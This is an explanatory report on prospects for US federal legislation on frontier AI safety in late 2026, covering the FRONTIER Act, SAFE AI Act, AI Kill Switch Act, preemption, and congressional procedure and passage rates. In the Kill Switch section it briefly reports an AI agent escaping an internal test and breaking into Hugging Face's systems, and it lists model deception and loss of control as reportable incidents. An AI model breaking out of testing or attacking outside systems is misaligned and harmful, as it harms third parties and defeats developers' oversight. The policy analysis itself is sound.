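# When Congress might pass a federal law on frontier AI oversight

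## What a federal oversight law would be, and the votes it needs

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them for danger, publish a safety plan or report accidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in Congress on December 4, none close to a final vote.

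General federal law does apply to these companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, already applies consumer-protection law to claims about what AI products can do and how safe they are, according to a May 2026 analysis in the National Law Review. A company that lies about its safety work can therefore face a federal case, but no federal rule written for AI requires it to do that work.

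The systems at issue are usually called frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A bill needs a test that a court can apply, and most bills use computing power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is any entity that has trained or begun training such a model. California and New York add a size test of $500 million in annual revenue.

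Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research institute's comparison of state, European and industry rules, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above 10^26 operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. No Anthropic or Google model is on the list, probably because companies publish so little about training. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter state bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, more specialized models could turn out to be just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its threshold by regulation but not lower it, so if models below the threshold proved dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

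### What such a law could require

A frontier AI oversight law is an act of Congress that puts binding safety, testing, audit or reporting duties on frontier developers. The mildest of these duties is to publish a safety plan. In all nine frameworks that CSIS compared, the developer writes a plan, assesses the risks of its models, takes steps to reduce them and publishes the plan, often with redactions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the plan would have to name the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous and explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The danger covered is limited to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in which a model helps someone make a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's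 control.

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Such incidents would include theft of a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make the model work), loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. If someone faced imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

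An outside auditor can check whether a company did what its plan promised or judge whether the plan is any good. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes both a yearly compliance audit for large developers and, for the very largest, a continuing assessment by a government-licensed organization. Audits have been hard to enact. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York wrote mandatory outside review into their bills but removed it from the final versions, while Illinois kept it.

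The strongest provision is a power to make a company change course or stop. The FRONTIER Act would let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. In mid-2026, CSIS judged that a related idea, requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely, had lost support in the states. Six months later, Hashim and colleagues reported that all three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models.

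Many AI laws fall outside the definition. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which passed with wide support from both parties, made it a crime to distribute AI-generated intimate images without consent, but it does not regulate how developers test or secure their models. Limits on selling AI chips to China regulate chip sellers and their customers. A law that only canceled state AI rules would not count either.

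### Statutes and their substitutes

Much of what Washington has done on AI since 2025 has come from the president and the agencies. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband grant program. The order could not cancel those laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has repeatedly made this point, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler strongly opposes the order, but the administration's actions support his point. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law overriding state AI laws. Orders are also easy to undo. President Trump revoked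 President Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

A president can impose binding rules on private companies where Congress has already granted the power to do so. On June 12, 2026, according to CSIS, the government used export controls to bar people who are not U.S. citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. That month's executive order on testing models before release had no such authority behind it and set up only a voluntary program.

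An agency rule has the force of law, but only within the bounds of a statute. The agency must publish a draft, take comments and defend the result in court. A policy statement is weaker because it only explains how the agency reads existing law. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict, and Butler's group replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. A statute would also not take full effect the day it was signed, because agencies would first have to write rules. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans, and would give large developers at least a year before they had to publish one.

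Voluntary pledges can move much faster. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office formerly called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It looks for abilities that affect national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The companies take part by choice, and CAISI cannot fine one that withdraws. *The frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes CAISI as sidelined and short of money and talent. It also points out that the FRONTIER Act never mentions CAISI and gives nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. A June 2026 text from the House Science Committee would instead establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by statute. That would make a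 testing office harder to abolish, but it would not by itself impose any duty on developers.

Pressure from the White House can make a pledge feel like an order. The administration's new "SI Force" (for superintelligence) has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues even say that a Senate bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. But a statute would bind the next administration as well as this one, and it would give judges a text to enforce.

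### From committee to signature

After a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees. The chairs decide whether to hold a hearing and then a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on it. Usually nothing requires them to, and most bills go no further. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on July 23, and as of early September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their own committees' jurisdictions.

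A bill can pass the House with a simple majority, so a united majority party needs no votes from the other side. The majority party's leaders also control the calendar, and bills they dislike seldom get a vote. A faster procedure for uncontroversial bills requires a two-thirds majority.

The Senate is harder, because its rules let senators prolong debate to prevent a vote. Ending the debate requires a procedure called cloture, which the Congressional Research Service's *Invoking Cloture in the Senate* (2017) describes. Sixteen senators sign a motion, which waits until the second day of session after they file it. Then 60 of the 100 senators must vote for it, after which the Senate may spend up to 30 more hours on the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that most bills can go through this process twice, once on the motion to take up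 the bill and once on the bill itself. A bill therefore needs floor time as well as 60 votes, since if opponents use every hour, a motion filed on a Monday leads to a final vote on the Tuesday of the following week at the earliest.

A bill that touches AI can get 60 votes in the Senate. On November 9 senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that also deals with the electricity costs of data centers, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. There is one way around the threshold, a process called reconciliation that lets budget bills pass by simple majority. But its rules exclude provisions whose effect on spending or revenue is only incidental, so requirements to report incidents or submit to audits would almost certainly be kept out.

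Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or send it back. If he does neither, it becomes law without his signature, unless Congress has adjourned and cannot receive a veto, in which case the bill fails. If he vetoes the bill by returning it, Congress can still enact it by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes.

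### Must-pass bills and the end of a Congress

Some bills pass because Congress feels it can't let them fail. The clearest example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027 by mid-October. Government funding bills are another example. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* notes that parts of the government would shut down if Congress missed a December 11 deadline.

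A measure that cannot get a week of Senate time on its own can be attached to one of these bills. It needs the same number of votes, but a senator who opposes it has to vote against the whole defense bill to stop it, and a president has to veto the whole bill. Getting a measure into the bill is hard because a small group of leaders and committee chairs settles the final text. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to attach chip-export bills to this year's defense act, with support from Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. None of the measures they list for attachment would put safety duties on developers.

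All this is happening in a lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress, when members who have lost or are retiring still vote. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires, and a sponsor in the 120th Congress has to reintroduce it and take it through committee again. The frontier bills would lose little progress, since one of the three is still a discussion draft, another was new in December and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Unless Congress attaches a last-minute rider to another bill, the earliest realistic date for a law is in the next Congress.

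### Floor or ceiling

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, and it affects who will vote for a bill at nearly every stage. Suppose Congress orders developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while one state allows 15 days and another requires a report within 24 hours. If the federal rule is a floor, it displaces the weaker 15-day rule, but the 24-hour rule survives. If the federal rule is a ceiling, it displaces both state rules, and every developer in the country has 72 hours to report.

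The FRONTIER Act began as a ceiling in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan announced a change to a floor on November 19, and Lau and colleagues add that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, saying at a December 1 panel that the real question for industry was whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not". A floor does not guarantee such an approach, and it is also harder to apply than the 72-hour example suggests. A state might allow more time but require reports on many more kinds of incident, and someone would have to decide whether that law is stronger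 or weaker than the federal one.

### What could move a bill

A serious incident affects the committees first, because it gives chairs a reason to hold hearings and makes it awkward not to. If the harm is grave enough, it may also win over senators who would otherwise vote against cloture. State laws matter most in reaching the 60 votes that cloture requires. Companies that face differing state rules have reason to want a single federal one, and their lobbying can win votes from members who would not support a safety bill for its own sake, usually in return for preempting state laws. Public opinion affects the floor votes in both chambers, and it matters far more if people choose candidates on the issue than if they only tell pollsters that they favor regulation.

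The majority party chairs the committees and decides what the House votes on. It has less control in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, four short of the 60 needed for cloture. The president can veto a bill, and his position affects its chances well before it reaches him. Senate leaders are reluctant to spend a week of floor time on a bill he has promised to veto, and members of his party are reluctant to vote for it.

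## The bills before Congress at the end of 2026

The FRONTIER Act began as one part of the 269-page Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the text as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The draft's four parts dealt with frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

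The frontier rules applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among them. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), these companies would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. They would have been barred from retaliating against employees who reported problems, and violators would have faced civil penalties and court injunctions. Most of these duties came from existing state laws. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the draft with those laws by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also lists independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that assess a developer's safety measures. These organizations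 became the center of the later bill.

In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected this to displace a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

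Trahan defended the bargain in an interview with Hendrix. She thought a single national standard made sense for training models, while states should keep control over areas where AI affects people directly, such as hiring, housing, health care and credit. "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard," she said, adding that preemption without one would amount to a moratorium. The three-year limit was meant to make Congress revisit the subject. She contrasted it with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, which Congress never had to re-examine.

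Her distinction between development and use is not always clear. Labeling rules for AI output concern what people see after release, yet her office counted part of California's labeling law as a rule on development. Courts would have had to decide many such cases within three years.

The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labor unions, and consumer groups including Public Citizen and Public Knowledge objected to the preemption clause. Two technology trade groups supported the draft. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Representative Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but advised against passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

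### Why one draft became eleven bills

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), a single bill on so many subjects would have gone to as many as eight House committees, each of which could have held it up. The sponsors therefore divided the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject.

The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved the bills assigned to it in July. Saxena's article first credits the committee with approving all 11, but later describes bills going to several committees, so the narrower claim is safer. None of them had reached the House floor by September 17. Those bills would mostly fund research or training and put no safety duties on developers.

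The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. LegiScan lists six sponsors, three from each party. Even this narrower bill had to go to two committees.

The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising the text in response to comments, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes statements from members of Congress. Public Knowledge, one of the June critics, supported the revised text, but the argument about state law remained unsettled. Capitol Releases also carries an endorsement from Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, who praised the narrower preemption and stronger audits but still wanted changes.

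### How the FRONTIER Act works

The June draft defined large developers by revenue alone. The FRONTIER Act also counts AI spending, which matters because a young company can spend billions on training before it has many customers. The House text totals each figure over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Because a company must meet both tests, one with no product and almost no revenue would stay out of the upper tiers however much it spent.

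Every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model's abilities, intended uses and risks. Besides the safety plan and yearly audit, large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department and report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

The verification organizations that very large developers must hire would have access to unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. They would judge whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing the likelihood and size of each. A verifier could therefore approve a model with a serious chance of causing mass deaths if the verifier also expected very large medical or economic gains from it. The bill sets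 no absolute limit on risk, and two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite answers.

The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The Commerce official in charge would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. But developers choose their own verifiers, and few companies are large enough to need one, so a verifier that loses a client may struggle to find another. Apparently to address this danger, the sponsors would require verifiers to disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent.

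The Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model has limits besides the expiry dates. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the ordinary maximum, and willful defiance would be a crime.

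The same section would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the president, whose administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models in June without the hearings or deadlines in this bill. A future administration could still give a different reason, such as protecting technology from foreign governments, so the limit's strength would depend on how courts read "grounds".

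States would lose power to write rules in three areas but would gain a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could opt in to receive companies' reports and could sue for the same penalties as the federal government. This role is unusual for a bill with a federal ceiling, and it may explain some of the support from consumer groups.

The preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas it covers. A court might read "new" as leaving existing state laws alone, although Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. State laws on the use of AI, the protection of minors and state purchases of AI would survive, along with laws that apply to every business.

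*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, raises a more serious problem. If a trade group persuaded a court that forcing companies to publish safety information violates their freedom of speech, the federal transparency rules would fall, but the ban on state rules could remain in force because the bill does not make one depend on the other. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has used that free-speech argument against state internet laws. A sentence ending preemption whenever the federal duties lapse would fix the problem. The post also calls it regrettable that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection, which covered the whole industry and which employees could not sign away.

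### Trahan's revision and the split with Obernolte

Sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would change its federal standard from a ceiling to a floor. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose and undergo audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast.

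Politico also reported that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte. Obernolte could still accept the changes, but their original bargain depended on preemption. He agreed to audits, penalties and a power to suspend models in return for one national rule. If the federal law only set a floor, those requirements would remain and California could still add its own.

Trahan has less need to make concessions to win a Republican partner in the House, which her party will control from January. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, would reject any bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also reports that he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, with a federal floor. If Trahan had kept the ceiling, she would have had to defend it against a member of her own party's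 leadership.

She could lose support from Democrats too because of the revision. Scott Peters of California, one of the bill's original Democratic sponsors, praised it in July for its clear, uniform standards in place of a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. If the bill passed the House with Democratic votes alone, it would still need Republicans in the Senate. Obernolte's support would matter most there, as evidence that the bill isn't partisan.

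### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the best evidence that some Republicans will accept a floor. Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, published its outline with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, on the same day as Trahan's revision. Maloy says the bill would bring in outside reviewers and leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). For a Republican from a state that wants to write its own AI rules, a floor protects state authority.

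The duties are much the same as in the FRONTIER Act: a safety framework, incident reports and more openness about frontier models. Jacobs adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The November announcement does not specify the size of the penalties, the agency that would enforce the law or how large a model must be to be covered.

Beyer said the outline was a way to gather comments while the sponsors worked with the committees that would handle the bill. The three published a discussion draft of the full text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, which reprints official press releases. Like the June draft of the Great American AI Act, it must still be introduced as a bill before a committee can vote on it.

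Maloy is one Republican, and House Republican leaders have not endorsed her position. But her support weakens the claim that only Democrats would back a bill with a floor.

### A power to shut models down

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require much less paperwork. He introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on the same July day as the FRONTIER Act. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The department could then order a company to slow or shut down a system, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

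To fall under the bill, a system must have cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud-computing prices, and a company that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Setting the training threshold in dollars avoids a fixed technical limit that would soon go out of date. But as chips become cheaper, a developer could train a more capable model without crossing the threshold.

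The bill would leave out an important kind of accident, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

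The FRONTIER Act would probably do better in such a case. It covers models used only inside a company, and its definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control. That definition excludes deception that a developer deliberately provokes in a test, but escaping from a test and attacking an outside company goes beyond deception.

### Senate bills and proposals further from the center

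The Senate's proposals rely more on government testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a Department of Energy program to test advanced models, bar developers from releasing those models if they refuse to take part, and impose fines of at least $1 million a day. A year later, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties could introduce an AI safety bill within a week. The Senate bill that Hashim, Irwin and Ford described in early December would require government approval before each release.

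Approval in advance is a much stronger power than an emergency order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company may release a model unless the government finds an imminent danger, so the government must act quickly and prove its case. Under a licensing system, the company has to wait, and delay costs it money rather than exposing the public to risk. That gives the government more leverage and developers a stronger reason to fight the bill. Licensing also requires many more government testers than Washington now has.

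Some members want to go further. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, published a framework on October 1 that would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would have to renew their charters every ten years and could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. She has not introduced the framework as a bill.

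Representative Greg Casar of Texas, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent, have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Neither this ban nor the proposal for charters has the Republican support it would need in the Senate. They may still help the milder bills, since companies worried about either one have more reason to accept audits.

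### Where the sponsors agree

The table compares the four House proposals that put safety duties on frontier developers and have sponsors from both parties.

| | Great American AI Act (draft, June 4) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, July 23) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917, July 23) | SAFE AI Act (outline, November 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers with $500 million or more in annual revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Systems costing over $100 million to train and earning $500 million a year | Frontier developers; no threshold in the announcement |
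| **Main duties** | Safety plan, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection | Safety plan, incident reports, audits, outside verification; Trahan's revision adds rules on self-improvement | Ability to shut down; incident reports within 15 days | Safety plan, incident reports, transparency, outside review |
| **Enforcer** | Commerce Department rules; courts | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Department of Homeland Security | No agency named in the announcement |
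| **Penalties** | Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order | Civil penalties; no amounts in the announcement |
| **Power to stop a model** | Court injunction | Commerce order, 45 or 90 days, renewable | Homeland Security order to slow or shut down | Emergency order in serious and immediate danger |
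| **State law** | Ceiling on model development for three years | Ceiling in three areas; floor in Trahan's revision | Lieu opposes a ceiling | Floor |

All four bills include incident reporting. All but Lieu's include safety plans and outside review, and each of the three newer bills would let officials stop a model in an emergency. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said at the conference Saxena covered in September that disclosure, transparency and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. A bill limited to those subjects would start with the most votes.

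The disagreement about state law affects all of the bills, and it is harder to compromise on than a number. Negotiators can settle on 72 hours or 15 days for incident reports, or move a revenue threshold up or down, but a federal law either preempts a state's stricter audit rule or leaves it in force. They could preempt some subjects and leave others to the states, as the July bill does, or let preemption expire, as the June draft did. Either would give each side less than it wants, but Trahan has accepted both in the past year.

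The choice of agency could also cause trouble. The FRONTIER Act would give the work to a new Commerce Department official, Lieu would give it to Homeland Security, and Hawley and Blumenthal prefer the Department of Energy. Each choice involves different House and Senate committees, whose chairs will want jurisdiction. Whistleblower protection should be easier to restore, because the American Leadership in AI Act, a separate bill that Obernolte and Lieu introduced in April, already includes support for AI whistleblowers.

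### Whether the House could still vote in December

In September, Obernolte hoped that Energy and Commerce would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act when the House returned in November. He also thought leaders could recombine the pieces of the June draft into a single bill for a floor vote in December. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 account of the FRONTIER Act mentions its introduction and Trahan's rewrite but no hearing, which suggests the committee did not hold one.

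House leaders can bring a bill to the floor without a hearing, so a December vote is still possible before the 119th Congress ends. They would first have to choose a text. The July version no longer has the full support of its lead Democrat, and its lead Republican has not accepted the revision. Speaker Johnson would also have to give the bill floor time. On September 16, Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked him to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. At the next day's conference, Liccardo complained that he had not seen a serious AI bill reach the floor.

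Lieu's bill is more likely to get a late vote because it is narrower and its two sponsors agree on the text. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session. But it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and the Senate would have only a few weeks to act after a House vote.

The sponsors have started preparing for January. Beyer and Moran, who back different bills, are founding co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with George Whitesides, a California Democrat. According to Lau and colleagues, the caucus has more than two dozen House members and plans to help write and advance AI bills. It can't hold a markup or send a bill to the floor, but sponsors of competing proposals can use it to agree on one text before the committees take them up.

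## How often Congress has regulated a new technology

Very few bills introduced in Congress become law. R Street Institute's *How Do We Measure What Congress Has Accomplished?* puts the share at nearly 7 percent at its peak in the late 1980s and at 2 to 4 percent in recent Congresses. The 118th Congress (2023 and 2024) enacted 274 laws, according to Legis1, a site that tracks federal legislation. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, counts 19,316 bills introduced, which gives a share of 1.4 percent. That total probably includes resolutions that cannot become law, so the true share is probably closer to 2 percent. Rogers gives 3.3 percent, but his 636 "passed" bills are more than twice the number of laws, so he is evidently counting measures that never became law.

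### Why the overall rate misleads

The count alone is a poor basis for giving the FRONTIER Act one chance in fifty, because it treats every bill as a separate attempt to make a law, and many are not. A member can introduce a bill without anyone's agreement, to please a group of voters or to put an idea on record.

The count also includes the same idea several times. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, are an example. In August, the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress* (2026) described seven proposals to ban contracts on particular subjects, such as war, elections or sports. Four had both a House and a Senate version, so the seven proposals had eleven bill numbers. If Congress enacts one of these bills, the other ten will still count as failures.

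Lawmakers also move text from one bill to another. The permitting bill that the Senate voted to take up on November 9 has the number of an old tax bill, H.R. 2347, because senators replaced that bill's contents. A tally by bill number would credit the tax proposal with the permitting bill's success.

A bill's chances also depend on how far it has come. Brookings' *House Workload, 80th-113th Congresses, 1947-2014* (2017) includes a later row showing that the House passed 896 of the 6,634 bills introduced there in 2015 and 2016, or 13.5 percent. Four years earlier the share was 8 percent. Passing one chamber is several times more common than becoming law, and a bill that has passed one is much more likely to be enacted than one still waiting for a hearing.

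The support of chamber leaders changes the odds most. According to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026), nine bills faced a first cloture vote between July 14 and December 1, 2026. Four got the 60 votes they needed and passed the Senate within two weeks of that vote: a spending bill, sanctions on Russia, rules for college athletes and the permitting bill. The other five fell short, including the annual defense bill and a bill on who pays for the grid upgrades that large electricity users such as data centers need.

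Nine votes are a small sample, and leaders sometimes schedule a vote they expect to lose so that opponents have to go on record. The spending and sanctions bills were also likely to pass from the start. Still, four out of nine is much higher than one in fifty. The FRONTIER Act's chances lie somewhere between those figures, since it has sponsors from both parties but no committee vote and no promise of floor time.

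Laws also tend to come late in a Congress. Legis1 counted 101 in the first 534 days of the current one, and found that earlier Congresses since 2003 passed close to half of their laws after that point, in the last six or seven months of the two-year term. Unless something unusual sped up a frontier AI bill, the second half of 2028 would be a more natural time for it to pass than the spring of 2027.

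### Five recent technology bills

Other recent attempts to regulate a technology are a better comparison. The table lists five, and its second column gives the date of the first serious version of each idea, which is often older than the best-known bill.

| Bill | First serious introduction | Furthest stage | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TAKE IT DOWN Act** (intimate images shared without consent) | June 2024 | Senate by unanimous consent; House 409–2 | Law, May 2025 |
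| **GENIUS Act** (stablecoins) | July 2023, when a House committee approved an earlier stablecoin bill; this bill, February 2025 | Senate 68–30; House 308–122 | Law, July 2025 |
| **CLARITY Act** (crypto markets) | July 2023, as an earlier bill; this bill, May 2025 | House 294–134; failed Senate cloture 49–50 | Stalled since September 15, 2026 |
| **Kids Online Safety Act** | February 2022 | Senate 91–3 in July 2024; no House floor vote in that Congress | Expired; sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025; not law |
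| **DEATH BETS Act** (wagers on war and death) | March 2026 | Senate by voice vote, November 19, 2026 | Waiting for the House; expires January 3 |

All five of these bills have passed at least one chamber, which makes them atypical. None of the frontier bills has come close to that. Even so, only two of the five have become law.

The Senate's roll call on the CLARITY Act's defeat records 49 votes in favor and 50 against, while National Law Review's *Senate Fails to Advance CLARITY Act* (2026) gives 50 in favor and 49 against. Frances (2026), writing for the crypto site Coinspeaker, explains that Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, changed his vote from yes to no once the motion was failing, because only a senator on the winning side can ask for another vote. The official count is the right one to use, though it understates the bill's support by one vote.

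### One failed vote that mattered and one that didn't

The GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, also failed its first cloture vote. Stablecoins are digital currencies whose value tracks an asset such as the dollar. The Senate voted 48 to 49 on whether to take up the bill on May 8, 2025, two months after it won bipartisan support in committee. Democrats thought the latest revision by its sponsor, Bill Hagerty of Tennessee, did too little to meet their concerns. Roll Call's *Senate stablecoin bill trips on cloture vote* (2025) reports that they also objected because it did not address the Trump family's stablecoin business.

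Dayen (2025), in *Crypto Bill Fails for Now, but Democratic Deal Remains Intact*, reported the same day that the deal still held. Democrats would get a vote on an amendment barring presidents and members of Congress from issuing digital currencies. Republicans were expected to defeat the amendment, and Democrats would then supply the votes to pass the bill. Even the bill's Democratic co-sponsors had voted no, because they had not seen the final text. Eleven days later the Senate voted 66 to 32 to advance the bill, and in June, according to a floor log from the Senate Periodical Press Gallery, it passed the bill 68 to 30.

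The CLARITY Act would have divided oversight of the wider crypto market between the Securities and Exchange Commission and the smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It too left committee with some Democratic support, on a 15-9 vote in May 2026, but the Democrats who voted for it were mainly trying to keep the talks going. One of them, Ruben Gallego of Arizona, said his vote "does not guarantee a vote on the floor", according to Capitol Releases' *Digital asset bill clears Banking Committee 15-9* (2026). In August the majority leader, John Thune, scheduled a cloture vote for September 15, and the weekend before that vote Republicans published new ethics language to try to win over Democrats.

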